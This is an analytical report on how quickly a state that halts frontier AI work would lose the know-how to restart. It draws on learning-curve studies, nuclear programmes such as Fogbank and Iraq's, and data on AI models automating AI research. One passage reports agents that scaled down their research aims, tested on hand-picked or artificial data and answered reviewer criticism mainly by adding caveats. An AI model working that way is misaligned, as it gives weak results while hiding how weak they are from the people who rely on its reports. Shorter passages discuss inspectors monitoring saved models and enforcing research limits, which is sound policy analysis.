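*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) gives the best-known estimate, based on monthly records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in the Second World War. The yards seemed to lose about 25% of their experience each month, which would leave 3% after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-estimated the rate with better data and found a loss of only about 4–6% a month.

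Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined the labour hours Lockheed spent on each L-1011 airliner. The hours per aircraft rose when output fell in the mid-1970s, although the company had already built more than a hundred. From these data, Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost 39% of its experience a year.

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson followed a car plant through about a year of production. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks, and the plant seemed to lose little know-how. When a second shift started work, its defect rate was close to that of the experienced first shift.

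The last column of the table shows the extra labour needed because of lost experience, assuming that each doubling of experience cuts the hours per unit by 20%, a common rule of thumb for manufacturing.

| Study | Loss of experience | Left after a year without production | Labour needed for the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | 25% a month | 3% | 3 times as much |
| Thompson | 4–6% a month | 48–61% | 1.2–1.3 times |
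| Benkard | 39% a year | 61% | 1.2 times |
| Levitt, List and Syverson | Little | No reliable yearly figure | About the same |

On these assumptions, a factory that has lost 39% of its experience needs about 17% more labour to build the same aircraft. An analyst who treats Benkard's 39% as lost capability therefore exaggerates the damage over short periods. If the rate stayed constant for ten years, less than 1% of the experience would remain and the job would take nearly five times as much labour, but none of the four studies comes close to testing that.

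The two shipyard estimates differ widely although they concern the same wartime programme, which is a reason to distrust any single rate, especially the 25% a month. The difference between the aircraft factory and the car plant probably has more to do with how each was run. When Lockheed cut production, it laid off some workers and moved others to unfamiliar jobs. The car plant's managers tracked defects and changed the process to prevent them, so new workers benefited from what earlier workers had learned.

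The economists inferred these rates from changes in output while production continued. None of them measured what happens when a factory stops for years and then restarts. They also couldn't fully separate what the organisation forgot from what individual workers took with them when they left. If an estimate already deducts for departing engineers in the "people" category, taking another 39% a year off know-how will count some of the same loss twice.

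The car plant is a reasonable model for an AI laboratory whose team stays together, keeps good records and continues to train permitted models. A fair starting assumption might be that such a team loses 5–10% of its experience a year. For a team that has scattered and kept poor records, a cautious assumption is 40–50% a year. No data from AI laboratories support either range, so the estimate should show the result for both.

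### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Over several decades, tacit know-how might disappear altogether. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this could happen to the know-how for designing nuclear weapons. They argued that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers for perhaps two generations, they could still make the weapons later but would partly have to reinvent them.

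MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, described in the version of their article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). By early 1943, physicists already understood the principle of the atomic bomb, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks and set off detonators almost simultaneously, none of which followed from the physics alone.

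MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield was "pretty good". Learning which approximations to trust took years of comparing predictions with tests. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

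MacKenzie and Spinardi's third body of evidence is the spread of the bomb to other countries. They argue that the Soviet and British programmes had to reinvent much of what they were trying to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945, but the first Soviet test wasn't until August 1949. The delay is weaker evidence than the interviews, because the Soviet Union also spent much of that time producing plutonium, which it would have needed however much its designers knew.

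MacKenzie and Spinardi accept some limits to their argument. A later team would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to build. It could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and it might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

The United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, which provided a check on part of the argument. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories tried to train new designers with simulations and old test data, some of it from the 1950s. Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, in *Repairing Credibility* (2012), examine how the laboratories worked to repair confidence in their knowledge without full tests. They essentially reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi that an organisation can compensate for the loss of one practice by developing others. The laboratories have continued to certify the existing warheads, but this required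 billions of dollars a year, and they did not have to start again from nothing. The American record is therefore good evidence that upkeep can preserve know-how, but not that know-how survives without it.

Other writers accept that know-how fades and ask what this means for disarmament. Some supporters of abolition hope that disarmed states could deter each other through their ability to rearm. Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, doubts that they could rely on this, because relearning weapons design after a long absence can be very hard. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit know-how as one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the institutions and materials that support the weapons.

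Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says that building a bomb requires, among other things, an institution that can manage a large construction project. This kind of know-how can survive in other industries. A state that still builds data centres and trains specialised models would retain part of what it needs for frontier AI, even if its old laboratories had closed.

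### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, an American submarine warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s and decided in the early 1990s to dismantle the plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so the agency reconstructed the process from old records, according to a Los Alamos journal article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

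GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes what went wrong. The NNSA used a small pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then interrupted the work to pay for other programmes. It started operations at the new plant about a year late, which halved the time it had planned for relearning the process. In March 2007, engineers found problems in the final batches. Despite an emergency effort, the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. Of the $69 million in extra costs, $22 million went on the production problems, $23 million on a substitute material and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready.

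The Los Alamos article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) traces the fault to a modern cleaning process that removed an impurity present in the original raw material. The impurity turned out to be essential, but the original staff had not known that it mattered. Bringing them back might therefore not have solved the problem, and even an excellent manual from the 1980s could have failed to mention the impurity.

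People disagree about how much of the delay came from forgetting. GAO said that the NNSA had kept few records and that almost all the expert staff had left. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe but admitted that retirements had made the work harder. The Center thought that poor planning and management were at least as important. GAO's timeline supports this, since the plant's opening and the warheads were both about a year late.

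Advocates of new warhead designs also cited the case, arguing that the old warheads relied on lost skills. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* objected that the agency had only needed to give Fogbank some priority.

The roughly eight years from the decision to usable Fogbank are a poor estimate of the time needed to recover the know-how, because much of that period went on construction or passed while the work had little money. The agency began successful production in spring 2008, about a year after engineers found the faulty batches. One year is closer to the time lost to missing knowledge, although it leaves out the time staff had already spent relearning at the pilot plant.

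### How far this applies to AI

AI developers can record their work much more completely than the makers of Fogbank could. They can save the code, settings and exact order of the data, and log the loss at every training step. Such a record includes details that nobody thought important at the time. Small experiments take hours or days, so engineers can test many possible causes of a fault in the time a chemical plant needs for a few batches.

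But reproducing an old run exactly requires the same software and usually the same kind of chip. Different chips can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the differences can grow over a long run. New chips also need new drivers and software libraries, which may not work with the old code. A training run could depend on an unnoticed quirk of an old library, much as Fogbank depended on its impurity.

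Replacing hardware can damage know-how even as it increases compute. A state that plans to restart should keep some of its old machines with their software, and have engineers move the code to each new generation of chips while someone still understands it.

Large training runs, like nuclear tests, are expensive and rare, and some faults appear only with tens of thousands of chips. A state that has lost its know-how would probably be slow to relearn how to handle those faults, but quick to relearn anything that shows up on a small cluster.

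An analyst can express this loss as the time a new team would waste. Suppose, for illustration, that the team's first large run fails twice, each time after six weeks, and that the team needs two weeks to find each fault. The lost know-how then adds 16 weeks to the rebuild time. Experienced engineers could estimate such delays for their own laboratory more easily than they could estimate the percentage of its know-how that remained.

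### Keeping know-how in use

Keeping good records takes fewer resources than any other form of upkeep, and the best time to make them is before the team breaks up. Published papers mostly leave out failed experiments, so the archive should include these, along with the reasons for choices that now look arbitrary. In interviews, engineers can describe faults they fixed but never wrote down.

A team also needs to train models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows new training runs below 10²² operations without approval. That is enough to train a model with about 9 billion weights, assuming 20 tokens per weight and six operations per weight per token. Sixteen H100s would finish the run in 18 days at 40% of their rated speed, roughly what Meta achieved with Llama 3. Renting them would cost about $15,000 at December 2025 prices.

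With the inspectors' approval, a team could do a run of up to 10²⁴ operations. A run that size would take 1,000 H100s about a month and cost about $1.5 million in rent. If each chip caused interruptions as often as in Meta's Llama 3 run, the engineers would have to deal with one about every two days. This would be useful practice, though well short of a frontier run.

The people who do these runs should include newcomers. If the same ten engineers train every model, their know-how will be lost when they retire, however carefully they document it. Pairing each of them with a younger colleague would help, but the agreement bans teaching prohibited research. The engineers could teach the methods for permitted models but would have to leave out anything that inspectors counted as frontier research.

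The $24 million that the NNSA spent on its assembly plant during the Fogbank delay went partly to maintaining the technicians' skills. It had been less careful with the pilot plant. According to GAO, the NNSA had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

### A test for assessors

An assessor can test a state's know-how by asking its present team to reproduce a small model that the original team trained in preparation for the state's last large training run. The team gets the archive, a cluster within the permitted limits and a deadline. The assessor compares the two models' losses and records how long the work took and which steps caused trouble.

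The team should first try the work without calling former colleagues. If it then succeeds only after calling one engineer, the state could lose that engineer's know-how if they resigned. If the team gets stuck because files are missing or no longer run, the problem is in the explicit know-how, and better archiving might fix it.

Success with a complete archive would be weak evidence of how well the team handles surprises. To test that, the assessor could add a hidden fault, such as a chip that occasionally corrupts numbers, and time how long the engineers take to find it. Repeating the test every year with a different fault would give a rough rate of decay for that laboratory, which would be more relevant than any rate from a shipyard.

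The team could test its judgment about scale by training models of three sizes and predicting the loss of a fourth, ten times as large, before training it. If the prediction is badly wrong, the team should not be trusted to plan a frontier run. A good prediction is less conclusive, because Kaplan's rule also worked well within the range tested. The estimate of rebuild time should therefore allow for at least one failed attempt at full scale, even if the team passes every year.

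## How far saved AI models can replace lost staff

A state that gives up frontier AI may still have its best model on disk. That model can write code, run experiments and look for faults, so a restart might need fewer of the engineers the state has lost. The size of the reduction depends on whether models can do the work alone or only help the experts who direct them.

### A file that does not wear out

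A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. The state can keep it as safely as its text archive. After ten years the model will be as skilled as on the day the state stopped its AI work. An engineer who had left AI for as long would have lost about a third of their skill, if it declined at the rate measured for Greek teachers. The state can also run as many copies of the model as it has chips for, though someone should load the model every year to check that the software still works on those chips.

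If the frontier is frozen and the state wants to return to the level at which it stopped, it can use its saved weights, and rebuilding takes only as long as loading and testing them. Lost staff matter when the state wants to go beyond its saved model or no longer has the weights.

Easy copying also helps thieves. Anthropic put off its training run partly to protect the next model's weights from theft. A state that keeps its weights for ten years has to guard them that whole time. If they were stolen, the state would still have its own copy, but a rival would have one too.

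### Owning a model and renting one

The company that trained a model normally holds its weights and might delete them or move them abroad, as it might with its experiment logs. An assessor should ask who in the government could get the model running within a week without a foreign company's consent.

A state that uses a foreign model over the internet has no copy of it to save. As with rented compute, the provider can close the account in a day. It can also withhold its best models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. A laboratory's home government might be able to secure such models before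 a halt, but a foreign customer could not.

### What models do in AI laboratories

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into production in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which it says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

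Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, covers more of the work. Anthropic rated 378 kinds of task on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involved). At level 3, the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, with none at level 5.

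Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, which is a reason to doubt them. According to the data site Globaia, Claude's ratings exactly matched staff members' own 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which has also used it to rate 62 research tasks. On that list, AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs, but people still choose what to work on and how to divide the compute.

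OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

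### Repeating work that somebody has already done

A state that restarts has to repeat a lot of earlier work, and models are good at this when the records are complete. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code and data behind a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic says models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

Rebuilding lost software is harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models can spend weeks recreating real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score by July was 56%.

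Agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have also done well on small training runs. At each release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. OpenAI advertised in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page document about the model doesn't mention this. None of this work involved pretraining a frontier model.

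Models can find some faults that usually take experience to diagnose. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs started crashing. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. Anthropic chose this example, so it shows that such a diagnosis is possible but not how often models succeed at one.

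### Where agents still fail

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on unpublished research. They gave the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, a $3,000 budget for model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started in sensible directions, close to those the authors had taken, but then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses along the way, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.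 GPT-5.6 Sol got similar results on one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and companies have released stronger models since. But the original authors, who noticed the failures, had spent months on the same questions. A state that restarts after losing such people might accept the agents' conclusions and plan a large training run around them.

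Anthropic's own tests of models' judgment had mixed results. It showed models the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

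In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23%. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a state is likely to lose the kind of judgment needed to predict what will transfer.

### Has the work become faster?

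In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had doubled the company's pace of progress. METR, an independent evaluator, then spent 11 weeks inside the company and concluded otherwise in November. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the overall speedup to AI, mostly to researchers using it as an assistant, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

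The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), replied that publishing this evidence would have given other developers a roadmap.

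Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its doubling threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expects from future models. Anthropic does not think that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, meets the threshold. Analysts should therefore no longer rely on the August finding, but the doubling is still an estimate for one company, on tasks that benchmarks can score.

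Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to square with a doubled pace, and self-reports of this kind are unreliable. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. Yet both figures could be right if the models speed up only part of the work. If they do a share p of it s times faster, then

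overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

A 12-fold gain on 55% of the work, with none on the rest, gives a speedup of 2.0.

### Do models replace experts or multiply them?

One view is that saved models can replace lost staff, so losing people and their tacit know-how matters less. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, that developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that models are already good at this. A restart should be easier still, because the state doesn't need to invent anything until it passes its old level. It has the code and logs of a run that worked, and a thousand copies of the model can read them. The models' judgment is also improving. On Anthropic's test of wrong turns, the best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% five months later.

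The opposing view is that models multiply the output of experts, so losing an expert reduces output more than it did before. If one engineer can direct 30 agents, the work of all 30 stops or goes wrong when the engineer leaves. Nearly all the gains at Anthropic came while some of the world's best researchers were choosing the problems and checking the answers. Thomas Kwa, writing in a personal capacity, makes the related point that if work other than coding holds up a project, even unlimited coding speed can raise output only by a limited amount. Code review has become such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it.

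The evidence suggests that saved models can replace lost staff on work that has a record to follow and an automatic check on the result, but that planning a training run larger than any in the archive still needs human experts, whose output the models can multiply.

A government could test whether saved models replace expertise or multiply it by comparing a team of former frontier engineers with a team of good programmers who have never worked on a large model. Each team would do two comparable jobs, such as reproducing an unpublished result from the archive, one with the saved model and one without. Suppose the experts take 4 weeks unaided and the newcomers 12 (invented figures). If models replace expertise, both teams should need about the same time with the model, perhaps 2 weeks. If models multiply it, the experts might need 2 weeks and the newcomers 6, still a three-to-one ratio. Former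 frontier engineers should grade the results blind, because newcomers may finish quickly with a wrong answer.

### Chips, rules and age

Running models as staff uses chips that the state also needs for training. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Its experiment on weak supervisors used about $18,000 of compute for 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At the December 2025 price, that would rent about 11 H100s per agent, including the chips for the agents' experiments. A thousand agents would need about 11,000 H100s, more than half of the 20,000 that the state in the earlier example owned at home. This estimate is crude, and newer chips would do the work more cheaply, but a state with few chips can't simply replace 500 engineers with agents.

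An agreement may also forbid using saved models this way. Scher's list of ways to enforce research restrictions includes chips that run only approved models, monitoring of what models do for their users, and measures to stop the spread of models capable of AI research. Scher notes that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections. Inspectors might therefore control saved models more tightly than former staff.

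Companies have begun to restrict this use themselves. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and its chief executive wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps to the 14 days. Inspectors would have the same difficulty checking how a state uses its saved models.

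A saved model's age matters if the frontier moves. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score, GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scores 122, and the best model of November 2026 scores 174. A state that had stopped in early 2023 would have saved a chatbot that could write short pieces of code, and that chatbot would hardly reduce its need for engineers today. This difference counts as part of the frontier's advance, as it does with engineers' skills.

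### What a state without its own weights could obtain

Any state can download open-weight models, and the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Stanford HAI puts the leading closed model 3.3% ahead of the leading open-weight one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Both comparisons use released models, so the lag behind the laboratories' internal models is longer.

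Four months can make a large difference when models improve quickly. Claude led 3% of Anthropic's research work in April 2026 and 26% in August. Some of that rise probably came from staff learning to use the models rather than from better models.

If all the leading states stopped at once, the best open-weight model would stay about four months behind the best closed one. If only one state stopped and others kept publishing the weights of new models, it could download each one, unless its own law prohibited this. It would then have a model near the frontier without training anything, for as long as foreign companies chose to publish weights.

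### Adjusting the estimates

If a state holds the model weights, has chips to run them and is allowed to use them for the restart, an analyst can reduce the estimated loss of staff, using the index to set the range. Work at level 5 needs no human, so models could replace that share of the lost staff. Work at level 4 needs only supervision, which the remaining engineers might be able to provide. In August 2026, 0% of the work was at level 5 and 26% was at level 4, so a reasonable reduction is 0–25%. For a state that has only open-weight models, 0–10% is more cautious.

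For tacit know-how the reduction should be smaller, perhaps 0–10%, because agents did worst at judging research directions and carrying results to a larger scale. No reduction should apply to the core group of a few hundred people. These ranges are judgments based mainly on one company's data, and they apply to a state that stopped in late 2026. A later stop would need new figures, because METR saw no clear bottleneck to faster progress over the following year.

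If the state has no usable model at the restart, the estimate should be lowered instead, because its engineers were used to working with one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Without that help, the remaining engineers might achieve 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 59%, of what they did before.

In the earlier example, the state had 54% of its engineering capacity after five years.

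| Model available at the restart | Engineering capacity after five years |
|---|---|
| Its own saved frontier model | 54–65% |
| An open-weight model | 54–59% |
| None | about 32% |

The reduction applies once, to the total loss at the restart. Applying it to the yearly rate instead would give a different result, and applying it to both would count the same model's effect twice.

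## Checking the estimate against programmes that stopped

The decay rates so far come from settings as different as Russian institutes, Greek schools and a supercomputer in Tennessee, so an estimate that combines them needs to be checked. No state has given up frontier AI, so the nearest comparisons are nuclear programmes that governments ended, a shipyard that went years without a new submarine to design, and AI companies that built a frontier team quickly.

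### Iraq's nuclear programme after 1991

Iraq is the best-documented case because, after the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, could visit the sites and question the scientists. Its two leaders seem to disagree about what had survived. Kay (2003), in *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report*, told Congress after three months of work that some key technical groups had "remained largely intact". The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a volume of the final report that Charles Duelfer delivered a year later, concludes that Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear programme "progressively decayed" after 1991.

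In early 1991 the programme had several thousand staff. It was running eight large electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya. These enrich uranium (raise the share of the isotope that a bomb needs) by sending charged atoms through a magnetic field. They had so far produced only micrograms of enriched uranium. Engineers were also running a single centrifuge on a test stand and drafting a first weapon design. The Gulf War stopped this work, and the programme lay idle for 12 years.

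| Input | Early 1991 | By the 2003 invasion | How the loss came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment equipment | Eight separators and one test centrifuge | No working plant | Bombing in 1991, then inspections |
| Documents | Complete sets | A few hidden collections | Mostly one handover in 1995 |
| Natural uranium | Hundreds of tons | Known stock still there | Little loss |
| Staff | Several thousand | Some teams together, others scattered | Gradual |
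| Skill at weapons work | Early and uneven | Probably weaker, but nobody tested it | Gradual |

The equipment was lost first. An Iraqi engineer estimated that the war destroyed 70–80% of what was in one separator building at Tarmiya, and inspectors supervised the destruction of much of the rest. Some large copper coils from the separators survived in storage until early 2000, when the government sent them to a metal company, most likely for scrap. A video from April 2002 shows workers feeding copper and coils into a smelter. Failure rates don't account for this kind of loss. Idle equipment can disappear because somebody else wants the material, and old AI chips in a warehouse could be lost the same way.

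Iraq also gave up most of its documents at once. In 1991 Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge, had ordered that a senior scientist keep at least one full set. When Kamel defected in August 1995, the government gave inspectors a large collection of papers and equipment. But two enrichment scientists, one of whom had run the centrifuge programme, still had documents and parts in 2003. Iraq's explicit know-how had therefore survived better than its official declarations suggested, though much of it depended on those two people.

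### What upkeep preserved

From 1992 Kamel moved staff, and in some cases whole work centres, into military research and factories. One scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that the purpose was to keep the staff together for a future weapons programme. The group thought it equally possible that the government was sending its experts where it needed them most. The motive hardly matters for an estimate of capability, because the work preserved some skills. Former separator engineers, for example, continued to work on electromagnets and transformers.

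The government also stopped scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. The Iraq Survey Group's *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI* (2005) describes a "law of scientific patronage" that gave selected scientists cash twice a year. One recovered list named 136 intended recipients, and the group could link 48 of them to the old weapons programmes, including chemical and biological ones.

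This upkeep was uneven. In 1997 a new head of Iraq's military industry, who felt no loyalty to the former nuclear staff, abolished their extra pay. Pay rose again in the late 1990s, when money from oil sales paid for new laboratories and projects with universities. Parts of the country's scientific base were therefore growing again. A single half-life fitted to the years after 1991 would not have shown this growth.

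Iraq's laser research is the clearest example of what related work can preserve. Before the war, a team tried to enrich uranium with lasers. Some of its members later developed lasers at a state company, and in 2001 a scientist there ran a copper vapour laser, a type that could be useful for enrichment. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had kept much of its laser know-how, but that only a few scientists had the knowledge and experience to restart the enrichment project.

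That mostly reconciles Kay with the final report. Kay described some of the teams, while the final report assessed whether the country could rebuild a programme. A team can stay together for 12 years and still have no plant to work in and no recent practice at the relevant work. An AI team that spent those years on medical models would be in a similar position, although it could probably test its old skills at far lower cost.

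There is little evidence on skill itself. The Iraq Survey Group wrote that skills specific to these weapons "undergo a natural decay", but it gave no measurements, and nobody asked the old teams to repeat any of their earlier work. Many of its best-placed sources were in custody. Senior detainees could talk to each other between interviews, and some may have feared prosecution, which would have given them reason to play down what they could still do. Duelfer explains in the group's covering note that, for the addenda, security problems had ended site visits and limited interviews to detainees and staff of one Iraqi agency.

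Iraq's programme had never mastered some of the steps in building a bomb, so an analyst who measured its decline from a working bomb would count as lost some skills it had never had. According to the Iraq Survey Group, work on casting uranium metal was just beginning in January 1991, and the few small pieces that engineers had made contained voids and impurities.

### How many experts were left

The available counts of Iraqi weapons experts cannot be used to derive a retention rate, because they cover different groups. UN inspectors had a list of about 3,500 people from all of Iraq's weapons programmes, based on Iraq's declarations. A senior Iraqi official told the Iraq Survey Group that the government had padded the list to confuse the inspectors, and that probably only 600 to 1,100 scientists had core expertise. The group could not verify this. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain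 Drain* reports that by August 2004, American programmes to find these experts civilian work had identified 400–500 relevant people.

Dividing the last figure by the official's range gives 36–83%, but this isn't a retention rate after 13 years, because the American programmes were looking for people who posed a risk in 2004, while the Iraqi official was estimating how many had ever had the core skills. Dividing by the 3,500 instead would give about 13%.

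Under the same assumptions, the earlier worked example for AI engineers predicts that the equivalent of 291 out of 1,000 engineers would be usable after 12 years. The Iraqi figures are too imprecise to confirm or refute that. But Iraq should have lost a smaller share of its scientists than the example predicts, because the example assumes that people are free to leave, and Iraq's government held on to its scientists by force.

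### How long a restart would have taken

The Iraq Survey Group gives no rebuild time for the nuclear programme, but it lists the work required. Iraq would have had to redevelop and retest its methods of making centrifuges, build thousands of machines, produce tons of uranium gas to feed them and learn to operate a plant. The designer of one of Iraq's pre-war centrifuges did not believe this was possible in the conditions of 2002. Even if every former engineer had come back on the first day, the time needed to build the equipment would have determined how long the rebuild took.

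People who knew Iraq's chemical weapons programme estimated how quickly it could resume production. According to Kay, Saddam Hussein asked a senior officer in 2001 or 2002 how long it would take to make new chemical weapons. The officer consulted experts and answered six months for mustard gas. In mid-2002 another expert told Saddam's son Uday that mustard gas would take two months and the nerve agent sarin two years.

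Iraq never tested these estimates. Two well-informed answers about the same product differed by a factor of three, and one expert's answers for two products differed by a factor of 12. The two men may have disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about what the government would accept. Two senior officials said that Iraq, lacking corrosion-resistant equipment, would have used ordinary stainless steel equipment and thrown it away after a few production runs. A state in a hurry can restart sooner than its former standards suggest if it tolerates waste. In AI, that might mean training on old, mismatched chips and accepting a much higher electricity bill.

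### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden never built a nuclear bomb, but for years it funded work that kept the option open. Thomas Jonter's *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* (2016) describes how the government put off a decision on nuclear weapons in the late 1950s and let its defence research institute continue "protection research", officially to learn how to defend the country against a nuclear attack. Much of what a defender needs to know about a bomb is useful for designing one. Sweden was also developing reactors that could have supplied plutonium.

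The government gave up the option in the second half of the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The institute wound up its remaining weapons-related research by 1972. For roughly a decade, Sweden officially had no weapons programme but kept many of the relevant people at work. It is therefore good evidence of what paid upkeep can do, but not of how fast a capability decays without it. A ban on frontier AI that exempted safety research could have a similar effect, because people who study how a dangerous model might be built are also practising the skills needed to build one.

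Materials can outlast the teams that used them by decades. Sweden still had about three kilograms of separated plutonium in 2012, when it sent the material to the United States.

South Africa went further than Sweden, both in building weapons and in dismantling its programme. It built six simple bombs and most of the parts for a seventh, then took them apart in 1990 and 1991, after President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Officials destroyed the design records, and the staff, a few hundred people, moved to other work. De Klerk told the public about the programme only in 1993.

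South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs and destroyed most of the programme, but it kept the bombs' highly enriched uranium, about 220 kilograms according to press reports, under international inspection. It also kept a civilian nuclear industry. Making such uranium is the slowest part of building a simple bomb, so if South Africa had changed its mind after a few years and expelled the inspectors, it could have built a bomb again fairly quickly, even without its old drawings. Similarly, a state that dismissed all its AI engineers but kept its chips and its best model's weights might be closer to a restart than its staff numbers suggest.

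### What makes stopping hard to reverse

Ritchie describes a weapons programme as a set of connected materials, skills, institutions, and shared beliefs that make the work seem necessary and legitimate. In Ritchie's "weak decline", the state no longer makes the weapon but the rest remains in place, so it can start again fairly easily. In "strong decline", the connections are so badly broken that they are very hard to restore. By this standard, Sweden before 1968 was hardly in decline, while Iraq's enrichment programme was probably close to strong decline by 2003. South Africa was somewhere between them.

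The list includes institutions and beliefs, which are easily left out of an inventory of people, chips, data and know-how. Beliefs affect how many former staff would return if asked. In the earlier example, 90% of the engineers in permitted AI work and 40% of those in other jobs would return within six months. Suppose that after five years the public regards frontier AI much as it regards chemical weapons, and these shares fall to 60% and 10%. The number of usable engineers then falls from 539 to about 310, even with no further emigration or loss of skill.

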